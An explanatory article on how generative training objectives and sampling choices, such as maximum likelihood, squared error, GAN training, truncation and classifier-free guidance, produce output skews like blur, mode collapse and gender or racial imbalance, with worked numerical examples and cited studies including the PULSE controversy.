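# How generative training objectives create output skews that no designer chose

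## What an output skew is and how generative models are trained

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs or web text, and produces new items that resemble them. The new items often differ from the examples in consistent ways. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) found that when prompts don't mention looks, image generators produce faces that people rate as more attractive than photographs of real people. An output skew is a systematic difference between what a model generates and a stated point of comparison. "Systematic" means that the difference persists over many outputs, so a thousand pictures of handsome doctors might be evidence of a skew, but a single picture is not.

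### The comparison decides the skew

An output skew can be measured relative to the data the model learned from, the real population, or what the user asked for. The same images can be skewed relative to one of these and match another.

Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, seems to exaggerate the gender skew in its training data, mostly because of which training images are counted. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared its pictures with the captioned web images it had learned from. About 10% of the generated engineers were women, compared with 25% in training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, so the model seemed to exaggerate the skew by 15 percentage points. But the prompts left gender out, and many of the captions included it. Among training images whose captions also left gender out, 10%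 of the engineers were women, the same as in the output. Across all the occupations they measured, the average exaggeration fell from 12.6 points to 4.4 when they kept only captions that omitted gender and resembled the prompts in wording.

More recent work mostly uses the real population as its baseline. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US workforce figures. Women are 16% of American engineers but were 3–4% of the generated ones. They are 48% of scientists but were 1–18% of the generated ones, depending on the version. The three older versions overrepresented women among pilots, at 12–20% compared with 9% in the workforce figures, though that is still far below an even split.

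Even when the workforce is the baseline, the result depends on which jobs and which country are compared. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, concluded that commercial image generators amplify occupational stereotypes relative to US labour data. The figures for stereotypically male jobs fit that conclusion, with men in 93.0% of the images and 81.1% of the workforce. But men were also overrepresented in stereotypically female jobs (22.5% of images against 17.0% of workers) and in neutral jobs (68.3% against 49.8%), so the skew was towards men in all three groups rather than towards a sharper stereotype. The country matters too. *BAFIS* (2026) compared the output from German-language prompts with German employment statistics and found no increase in gender bias over the workforce. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the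 generators leaned less towards men than the statistics did.

The user's request is the loosest of the three standards. A prompt for "a photo of an engineer" leaves gender open, so either gender satisfies it, and the model can be faulted only for producing the same gender nearly every time. Researchers often use an even split as a stand-in for this standard, but there is no natural figure for other features, such as how often a story's heroine should have a particular name.

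No designer chose a skew if it doesn't appear in any training objective, data label or instruction to the model. It still follows from choices people made, such as which images to collect, which error to minimise and whose ratings to trust. Contreras gave 13 generators the same 75 prompts, and the share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3%. He takes this as a sign that a large skew results from design and can be avoided. The spread supports that, although each model supplied only about 75 images and Contreras works for the company whose evaluation tool he used.

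### Distributions and sampling

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible output, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of item, 60% A and 40% B. The mode of this distribution is its most probable outcome, A. A distribution with several separate peaks has several modes. The mean is the average. If A stands for the number 1 and B for the number 6, the mean is 3, which never occurs in the data.

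Sampling means drawing an output at random according to the probabilities. If a model has learned exactly that A has a probability of 60% and B 40%, sampling from it returns A about 60 times in a hundred and B about 40 times. If a second model has learned the same probabilities but always returns the most likely answer, it returns A every time. Its training was just as accurate, and the two models differ only in how they turn probabilities into an output.

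The second model's behaviour is sensible for some purposes. If the task is to guess the next item in the data, always answering A is right 60% of the time, while faithful sampling is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A person who asks once may well prefer the most likely answer. The absence of B becomes noticeable only when someone collects many answers.

Most systems let their operators choose a point between these extremes, usually by setting the temperature. Temperature rescales the model's raw scores before they become probabilities (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. A temperature of 0.5 turns the 60/40 split into roughly 69/31, 0.2 turns it into roughly 88/12, and 2 turns it into roughly 55/45.

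### Maximum likelihood and the two KL divergences

The standard way to learn a distribution is maximum likelihood: adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, until the training examples are as probable as possible under the model. In practice the computer minimises the average of −log(probability) over the examples. In the two-item case, a model that gives A the probability p earns an average score of

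0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p),

which is highest at exactly p = 0.6. A model that put everything on A would give B a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its score would be the worst possible. Maximum likelihood by itself supplies no reason to drop B.

Another way to describe the same training uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first:

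Forward KL = Σ data(x) × log[data(x) / model(x)]

Reverse KL = Σ model(x) × log[model(x) / data(x)]

The sums run over all possible outputs x. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising forward KL is equivalent to maximising likelihood, because the two objectives differ only by a constant that training cannot change. Some possible models of the 60/40 data compare as follows, using natural logarithms.

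| What the model produces | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 0 | 0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100% A | infinite | 0.51 |
| 59.4% A, 39.6% B, 1% C | 0.01 | infinite |

Forward KL is infinite when the model misses something in the data, and reverse KL is infinite when the model produces something the data lack, here the stray C. A model that minimises reverse KL may therefore concentrate on one or a few peaks and neglect the others, which is why textbooks call it "mode-seeking". *TMPO* (2026), a proposal for tuning image generators, overstates this effect by claiming that a model can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty. The missing B contributes zero to the sum, but the excess of A contributes 0.51, so the faithful model still has a lower reverse KL.

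GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the textbook contrast depends on the model being too simple to fit the data. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one hump, and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to draw two humps will reproduce both if either measure is fully minimised. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the use of reverse KL somewhere in training does not, on its own, explain why a large model neglects B. One also has to ask which distribution the training targeted.

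### How the main kinds of model learn

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate, and adjusts the generator so that its images receive higher estimates. Training never computes how probable a real image is under the model, so the infinite penalty for missing part of the data disappears. Lai and colleagues show that, with the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the data and the model each with an equal mixture of the two and is never infinite. This divergence is about 0.16 for the model that produces only A. GANs were notoriously unstable to train, and they now serve mainly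 as auxiliary parts of other systems, particularly diffusion models.

Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, learn to remove noise. Developers add random noise to a training image in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to undo the steps. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. A text-to-image model also receives the image's caption during training, and the user's prompt when it generates an image. This training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, so in principle it pushes the model to cover everything in the data, as maximum likelihood does. The outputs also depend on how images are sampled. Developers commonly add guidance, which pushes each image to follow the prompt more strongly than the model learned to, and this can change the mix of outputs without further training.

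A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns the probability of each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. The model is trained by maximum likelihood, with a loss equal to the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes prompting a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.

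Everything after the base model is post-training. It usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to a curated set of questions and good answers. Preference training follows. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and developers fit a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single score, to predict the picks. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

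1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The comparisons record which answer won and nothing about why, so any feature that tends to accompany winning can raise the score. Length is a familiar case.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is

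average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The second term is a reverse KL, with the starting model in place of the data. The larger its weight β, called the KL coefficient, the closer the tuned model stays to the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model, by training the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Diffusion models can also be trained on preferences.

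Preference training changes what counts as a perfect result. A base model's ideal is to reproduce the 60/40 split in its training data. Once developers add a reward to the objective, and raters favour A even slightly, a model that still returns 60/40 no longer maximises the objective they set.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

In mode collapse, a model produces only a small part of the outputs it should cover, like the model that always answers A. It can happen to a single model whose training data all came from people. Xie and Hu define model collapse as the decay of generative models over successive rounds of training on generated data. Each model under-represents some rare items, so the next one learns from data in which they are rarer still. In the extreme case, where no real data enter after the first round, all outcomes but one eventually disappear, and each outcome's chance of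 being the one that remains equals its original share. A chain that starts from the 60/40 data would end with only A in 60% of runs and only B in the other 40%. Keeping enough real data in every round reduces the decay.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on model collapse, counts at least eight definitions of the term, one of which, the disappearance of modes from the real data, is also called "mode collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) lists the loss of rare cases separately, as "coverage collapse". The two processes can also reinforce each other. Low-temperature sampling removes rare items from one model's output. If the next model trains on that output, it has fewer rare items to learn from, whatever temperature its operators choose.

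## Why squared-error training produces averages

### Regression toward the mean

Unusually tall parents tend to have tall children, but the children are, on average, less unusually tall. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the scientist Francis Galton published the height data behind what he called the law of regression. In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), he estimated that a man's height differs from the population average by two-thirds as much, on average, as the mean height of his two parents does. If the parents' mean differs from the population average by 9 cm, the son's height differs from it by about 6 cm on average.

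The modern formula, for two quantities X and Y on the same scale that have a straight-line relationship, is

E[Y | X = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ).

The left side is the conditional mean, the average of Y over all cases where X equals x. The population mean is μ, and ρ is the correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. With ρ = 0.5, the formula predicts that a man 10 cm above the mean will have a son 5 cm above it.

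These predictions have only half the spread of the data. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the predicted heights have one of 3.5 cm. The sons' actual heights still have a standard deviation of 7 cm, as their fathers' did, because they scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of about 6.1 cm (7 × √(1 − ρ²)). So a program that listed the predicted heights as if they were a new generation would produce too few tall and short men. To get a realistic generation, it would have to add a random deviation to each prediction.

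### The conditional mean and blur

Many neural networks learn by minimising squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. The conditional mean is always the best prediction by this standard. To see why, fix the input x, write m for the conditional mean and a for any other prediction, and average over all cases with that input:

E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + 2(m − a) × E[Y − m] + (m − a)².

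The middle term is zero because Y's deviations from its mean average to zero. The first term doesn't depend on a. The last term is zero when a = m and positive otherwise, so m gives the smallest error.

Under squared error, the best prediction may be a value that never occurs in the data. In the earlier example, 60% of the data were the number 1 and 40% were the number 6. Predicting the mean, 3, gives an average squared error of 6, while predicting 1 gives 10 and predicting 6 gives 15. Under absolute error, where the penalty is the distance between the prediction and the actual value, the best prediction is the median, which is 1.

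Minimizing squared error is also a special case of maximum likelihood. If a model assumes the true value follows a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, then −log(probability) is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Averaging therefore comes from fitting a single peak to data that may have several.

In images, the average looks like blur. Suppose a row of six pixels contains an edge between black (0) and white (1), and the input leaves two equally likely positions for it:

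| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Edge on the left | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Edge on the right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1 |

A network that always draws the left edge is right half the time and gets two pixels wrong the other half, for an average squared error of 1. The grey band is never right, but its squared error is always ½, so a network trained on squared error learns to draw it. If the edge could lie in many places, the network learns a gradual ramp.

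The same thing happens in super-resolution, which turns a small image into a large one. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) showed in *PULSE* that the optimal output under squared error is the average of all realistic large images that shrink to the given small one, weighted by how common each is. Fine texture such as hair differs from one candidate to the next, so averaging blurs it. They point out that a better network architecture can't fix this, because the blurred image is the correct solution to the problem the developers set.

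Variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, produce blurry images for a similar reason. An encoder compresses each image into a short, noisy code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. In the common version, the decoder trains on squared error. Several images can produce the same code, and the output that minimizes the error for that code is their average. A new code drawn at random gives a new picture, but it is still an average of neighbouring images.

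### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that replacing squared error with another measure of similarity doesn't remove the problem. They judged restored images by two standards. Distortion is the images' average dissimilarity from the originals, by whatever measure one chooses. Perceptual quality is how close the distribution of restored images is to the distribution of real ones, which determines how well an ideal judge could tell them apart. When the damaged image doesn't fully determine the original, there is a limit to how good a method can be on both. Near that limit, a method can reduce distortion only by making its outputs less like real images as a group.

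Choosing the single most probable original avoids blur but still gives the wrong distribution. In one of Blau and Michaeli's examples, the original is −1, 0 or +1, and the observation is that value plus random noise. If the probabilities are 40%, 20% and 40% and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the most probable value given the observation is never 0. They also restored noisy pictures of handwritten digits from a collection in which one picture in eleven was blank. As the noise grew, the most probable restoration was blank more often. All the blanks are identical, so their probabilities add up, while each digit image is rare.

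Posterior sampling matches the real distribution by drawing at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probabilities given the damaged image. Blau and Michaeli proved that its squared error is exactly twice the minimum, so perfect realism never requires a larger error than that. In the edge example, drawing the left or right edge at random gives an average error of 1, compared with ½ for the grey band.

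Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution methods. None combined very low distortion with very high realism, and the most realistic had nearly twice the mean squared error of the most accurate. The same trade-off appears in *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling* (2026), which reconstructed three-dimensional scenes from partial views by drawing 20 samples for each. Averaging the samples improved the standard accuracy score, which is based on squared error, but the result was oversmoothed and no longer showed the range of possible structures. Blau and Michaeli also extended the idea to compression, where file size trades off against both distortion and realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) reviews the resulting field.

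### The PULSE dispute

Menon and colleagues designed PULSE to avoid averaging. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a list of random numbers into a photorealistic face. PULSE starts from a random list, generates the face, shrinks it and compares it with the small input image. It then adjusts the list to reduce the difference and repeats the process 100 times. Different starting lists lead to different sharp faces that all shrink to nearly the same input. Forty raters gave PULSE's faces an average of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.77 for FSRNet, a method built for pixel accuracy.

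In June 2020, users found that PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. PULSE's developers wrote that "this bias is likely inherited from the dataset". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also blamed the data. Timnit Gebru, an AI fairness researcher, objected that data are not the only source of bias. According to The Gradient, LeCun replied that he had meant this particular case, in which "the bias clearly comes from the data".

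Other critics suspected that the method was at fault. The artist Mario Klingemann ran a different search on the same StyleGAN model, starting from several random points, and got more non-white faces from the same pixelated image of Obama. In Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, Fabian Offert noted that StyleGAN's training data were more diverse than PULSE's results. He reported that two other critics considered mode collapse in the GAN the likely cause.

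Menon and colleagues tested several explanations in a revised version of their paper. Widening the search and trying more starting points had no apparent effect, which seems to conflict with Klingemann's result. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people's photographs, 83.4% of white people's and 90.2% of Latino people's, but these differences don't explain a drift towards white faces. Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias came mostly from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black. They said mode collapse might also have contributed. But those percentages describe StyleGAN's output, so they can't show whether the training data were skewed or the GAN had lost part of them.

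In a later experiment, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained a StyleGAN on 80% dogs and 20% cats (*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*). They then used PULSE and posterior sampling with this same model to enlarge the same tiny pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats. With 8 × 8 pixel inputs, PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats, so only about 5% of its outputs were cats. Posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, which kept the share of cats at about 18%. When they trained the StyleGAN on 80% cats instead, PULSE turned nearly all the dogs into cats.

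Jalal and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blurry picture. Since dogs are four times as common, the animal is still a dog with probability at least 2/3. A method that always picks the likelier animal will therefore never produce a cat. PULSE doesn't calculate these probabilities, so the argument is only an analogy for its search. But the experiment shows that the search can greatly exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Posterior sampling doesn't equalize the two groups' error rates either. It got 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs wrong.

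LeCun's explanation was therefore incomplete. A skewed generator and a search that favours the majority can both contribute, and no one has measured how much each did in the Obama case. Averaging does not explain the result well, because an average of the possible faces would have been blurred, with intermediate features, while PULSE produced a sharp face with the features of the majority.

### Why diffusion models don't blur

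Diffusion models produce sharp, varied images even though they also train on squared error. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the denoising network learns only the conditional mean, the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. An ideal network given almost pure noise would return something close to the average of the whole training set.

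Instead of outputting that average, the sampling program moves the noisy image part of the way towards it, then has the model make a new prediction from the slightly less noisy result. Fewer clean images are compatible with this new input, so the next average covers a narrower range. After enough steps, practically one image remains compatible, and the prediction is practically that image.

The simplest example has data at only two points, −1 and +1, each with a probability of ½. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ and call the result x. The probability of observing x is proportional to e^(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) if the original was +1 and to e^(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) if it was −1. After cancelling common factors, the conditional mean is

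(e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²),

where tanh is the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to +1. At x = 0.5 with σ = 2, the ideal denoiser returns 0.12, since the noise is so strong that x says little about the original. At the same x with σ = 0.5, it returns 0.96.

A sampler can start at x = 0.5 with σ = 2 and halve the noise at each step. Each halving moves x halfway to the current prediction, and the last step moves it all the way.

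| Noise σ | Current x | Prediction tanh(x/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The output is +1, a real data point, even though every prediction along the way was an average. Starting at −0.5 gives −1 by symmetry, so random starting points produce both values equally often. The random start supplies the scatter that was missing from the predictions of sons' heights. With an exact denoiser and many small steps, the sampler reproduces the data distribution, including the proportions of its rare items.

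### When averaging returns

The argument holds only if the sampler takes enough steps. In the example, a sampler that stopped after one step would output 0.12, which matches neither data point. Starting from stronger noise makes this worse. At σ = 10, a typical x is about 10 or −10, and a single step gives about 0.1 or −0.1.

De Bortoli and colleagues tested this with two clusters of points. When a noisy point could have come from either cluster, an ordinary diffusion model's guesses gathered around the average. The researchers then trained a network that takes an extra random input, with a loss that favours guesses that are close to the truth but also different from each other. Its guesses spread over both clusters roughly correctly. On images, the new method did better than ordinary diffusion with few sampling steps. Its advantage on a standard quality score was a factor of about three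 for models told what kind of image to make and about 1.5 for the others. With many steps, ordinary diffusion was best.

One-step image generators nevertheless work well now. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (Asiimwe, Yang et al., 2026) studied several, including MeanFlow and FLUX-schnell. A flow model, a close relative of diffusion, learns the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move at each moment. MeanFlow instead learns the average velocity along the whole path, which leads straight to the path's end (*Preconditioned One-Step Generative Modeling for Bayesian Inverse Problems in Function Spaces*, 2026). The "mean" in its name is an average over time, not over images. In the two-point example, the path from 0.5 ends at +1, so a network that has learned the average velocity goes there in one step, whereas the ordinary denoiser would go to 0.12.

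Asiimwe and colleagues also applied the output layer of these networks to their intermediate layers. In MeanFlow and FLUX-schnell, the image became cleaner from layer to layer, much as it does from step to step in an ordinary diffusion model. "Drifting" models, which generate images in one step without learning a path from noise to data, didn't show this pattern, so a network can avoid averaging without gradually denoising the image across its layers.

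Averaging can also recur when someone uses a diffusion model to restore a damaged photograph. At each step, the program has to estimate how well the clean images that are still possible fit the photograph. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) describes a method called DPS, which saves computation by replacing those images with their mean. The mean may fit badly even if every image fits well. For example, if the photograph showed only that the square of a hidden value is 1, both −1 and +1 would fit perfectly, but their average, 0, would not.

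### What "AI output is an average" gets right and wrong

Systems that train on squared error and return the prediction itself, such as older super-resolution networks and the decoders of many variational autoencoders, output averages. Each prediction inside a diffusion model is also an average, and the final output is roughly an average if the sampler takes too few steps.

The claim that generative models output averages is wrong for a finished image from a diffusion model with enough steps, which is one draw from the learned distribution. A generated face may have nearly average proportions, but it isn't made by averaging the pixels of many faces, as a composite photograph is. The claim is also wrong for language models, which pick one token at a time and can't return a word halfway between "cat" and "dog".

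Averaging also doesn't explain the skew in many cases, because it pulls outputs towards intermediate values. An average of male and female engineers would look androgynous, but the Stable Diffusion models that Gupta and Brown tested drew recognisable men almost every time, which exaggerated the male majority among real engineers. A model that favours the more common outcome would produce that pattern, and guidance is one possible cause.

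## How image generators favour common outputs over rare ones

### Fitting one curve to two peaks

Suppose half the data form a bell curve centred on −3 and the other half form one centred on +3, both with a variance of 1. A model that can represent only one bell curve cannot fit both halves well, and the curve it learns depends on which KL divergence its training minimises.

Minimising forward KL gives the curve the mean and variance of all the data. The mean is 0, and the variance is 10, which is the variance within each half (1) plus the squared distance from each half's centre to 0 (9). Minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, with a mean close to −3 or +3 and a variance close to 1. Both positions are equally good, so which one training reaches depends on the starting point.

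| Single bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The wide curve covers both peaks, but it is highest at 0, where the data are sparse. About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2% of the data. The narrow curve produces only plausible values but misses half the data.

Researchers once used this contrast to explain why GANs produce sharp images. In theory, GANs minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which behaves somewhat more like reverse KL than forward KL. Ian Goodfellow, who led the work that introduced GANs, had believed this explanation but argued against it in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). A model has to leave out one of the peaks only if it is too simple to represent both, as GX-Chen and colleagues also stress. Reverse KL favours covering as many peaks as the model can represent,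 but GANs often covered far fewer. GANs that minimised an approximation of forward KL also lost variety. Goodfellow concluded that the problem came from the training procedure rather than the divergence.

### How GANs lose modes

The best possible discriminator gives an image x this probability of being real:

data(x) / [data(x) + model(x)].

If the data are 60% A and 40% B, and a generator makes 70% A and 30% B, the discriminator's estimated probability that an output is real is 0.46 for A and 0.57 for B. To match the data, the generator should shift ten percentage points of its output from A to B. But while the discriminator stays fixed, every additional B raises the generator's average score, so it would score highest by making only B. Once the discriminator adjusts to that, the generator would score highest by making only A instead.

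| Generator's output | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.46 | 0.57 | Only B |
| Only B | 1 | 0.29 | Only A |
| Only A | 0.38 | 1 | Only B |

Real training takes small steps, so the generator moves only part of the way before the discriminator adjusts. The two networks can still keep reacting to each other indefinitely. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues trained a standard GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. The generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the ring without ever covering all eight at once.

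A generator can also end up producing only some of the kinds of image in its training data, because the discriminator scores each image separately. A convincing picture of a dog gets the same score whether the generator's other pictures show different dogs or the same one. Images that the generator never makes don't affect its score, so training doesn't directly push it to make them.

Rare cases are especially easy to lose. Even with the best possible discriminator, omitting 1% of the data raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence by only 0.003, compared with 0.16 for omitting B from the 60/40 data. A generator of limited size may reduce this divergence more by improving its common images than by learning to produce rare ones.

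### Finding and restoring the missing modes

Researchers can count missing modes only in data whose modes they already know. Metz and colleagues stacked three random handwritten digits in each training image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many the generator produced. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, a standard GAN produced 30.6 combinations on average. The average rose to 327.2 when they "unrolled" the training, so that each generator update took into account how the discriminator would change over its next ten updates. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the averages were 628.0 without unrolling and 817.4 with it, so enlarging the discriminator helped more than unrolling did.

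Photographs don't come with a list of modes, so *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared the objects in 10,000 generated scenes with those in 10,000 real ones, using a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. The paper also looked for the closest match the GAN could produce to particular photographs, and found that the GAN left out people and fences rather than drawing them badly. This skew is hard to notice in individual images, because each church looks fine without people in front of it.

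One later fix, described in *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017), gave the discriminator two or more images at once, either all real or all generated, so that it could use repetition to identify generated images. The standard GAN produced 78.9 of the 1,000 digit combinations on average, while the version that judged pairs produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. On celebrity faces, the smallest standard GAN produced near-duplicates in every batch of 1,024 pictures. With pairs, this happened in a third of the batches. Lin and colleagues also point out that counting modes treats a combination as covered even if the model produces it much too rarely.

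Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, trained a generator with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. The relative loss in effect puts a boundary near every real image. With the same two stabilising penalties, the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations in the StackedMNIST dataset under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relative one. Mode collapse, in which a generator leaves out some kinds of image, is therefore not inevitable in adversarial training.

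### Truncation

Even a GAN that has learned rare images may rarely show them, because of how its operators sample from it. StyleGAN converts its random input into a list of numbers, w, and draws the image from that list. The truncation trick moves the list towards its average, w̄, before drawing:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

The generator tends to produce unusual images poorly because the training data contain few examples of them. Truncation improves the typical image by avoiding these unusual outputs. The parameter ψ sets its strength. Truncation has no effect when ψ is 1, and as ψ approaches 0, every output approaches the same face, which *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes as "a sort of an average face".

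At ψ = 0.7, each deviation of w from its average shrinks to 70% of its size, so the variance of w shrinks to 0.7², or 49%, of its original value. Variation in visible features needn't shrink by the same amount. StyleGAN's developers sometimes applied truncation only to the layers that control an image's coarse structure.

A modest reduction in spread can remove many rare cases. Suppose a feature appears whenever one normally distributed quantity in w is more than 0.84 standard deviations above its average, which happens in 20% of samples. At ψ = 0.7, the quantity has to start more than 1.2 standard deviations above average to pass the same threshold, and only 11% of samples do. At ψ = 0.5, the share falls to 5%.

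*Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) found that truncated faces had more frontal poses, flatter lighting, much less facial hair and lighter skin. The lighter skin reflects the training data, not the truncation formula. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) generated 10,000 faces at each of 11 levels of truncation and sorted them by race with an automatic classifier. Stronger truncation increased the share of white faces when the training faces were mostly white. When 80% of the training faces were Black, heavily truncated output was predominantly Black.

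### Classifier-free guidance

Reducing the noise in a diffusion model's sampler makes its images blurry, so trading variety for quality required another method. Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) used a separate image classifier to steer each denoising step towards the requested category. This raised precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and lowered recall, roughly the share of real images that the model could have produced.

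Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, obtained a similar trade-off without the classifier. They deleted the label from some of the training examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without a label. In a text-to-image model, the prompt takes the label's place. At each sampling step, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

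guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

Here w is the guidance strength, a single number unrelated to StyleGAN's list. A w of 1 gives ordinary sampling, and larger values go beyond what the model learned. (Ho and Salimans number the scale differently, so their w is one lower.)

The nominal target of guided sampling is a distribution proportional to

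p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w),

where p(x|c) is the probability of image x given the prompt c, and p(x) is its probability without a prompt. Suppose 70% of the people in a model's pictures are men when the prompt is "a photo of an engineer", compared with 50% when there is no prompt. At w = 3, the weight for men is 0.7³ × 0.5⁻² = 1.372 and the weight for women is 0.3³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.108. Men's share is 1.372 / (1.372 + 0.108), or about 93%.

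The result depends on the baseline as much as on the prompt.

| Men with the prompt | Men without a prompt | Nominal target at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 17% |

In the last row, men are the majority with the prompt but become a small minority under guidance, because the prompt makes them less common than usual. So guidance, in this idealised form, favours whatever the prompt makes more common than usual, which may not be the most common output. The nearly all-male engineers that Gupta and Brown found would fit the first row, but only a comparison at several guidance strengths could show how much guidance contributed.

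### Why guided samplers miss the nominal target

*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls it a popular misconception that guided samplers draw from this target. The formula describes finished images, but the sampler works on noisy ones, so at each step it would need the noisy version of the target. Guidance instead applies the formula to the noisy versions of p(x|c) and p(x), which gives a different result.

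To illustrate this with the engineers, suppose that noise replaces the person's gender with a coin flip in half of the pictures. The share of men with the prompt falls from 70% to 60%, and the share without a prompt stays at 50%. Applying the formula to these noisy shares gives 77% men, but adding the same noise to the correct target of 93% gives 71%. The sampler would therefore use 77% when it should use 71%.

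*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) derived the term that ordinary guidance would need to correct the error. This missing term acts as a repulsive force that encourages varied outputs. The error also depends on the sampler. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues review earlier work reporting that two standard samplers produce different distributions from the same guided model, and that neither matches the target.

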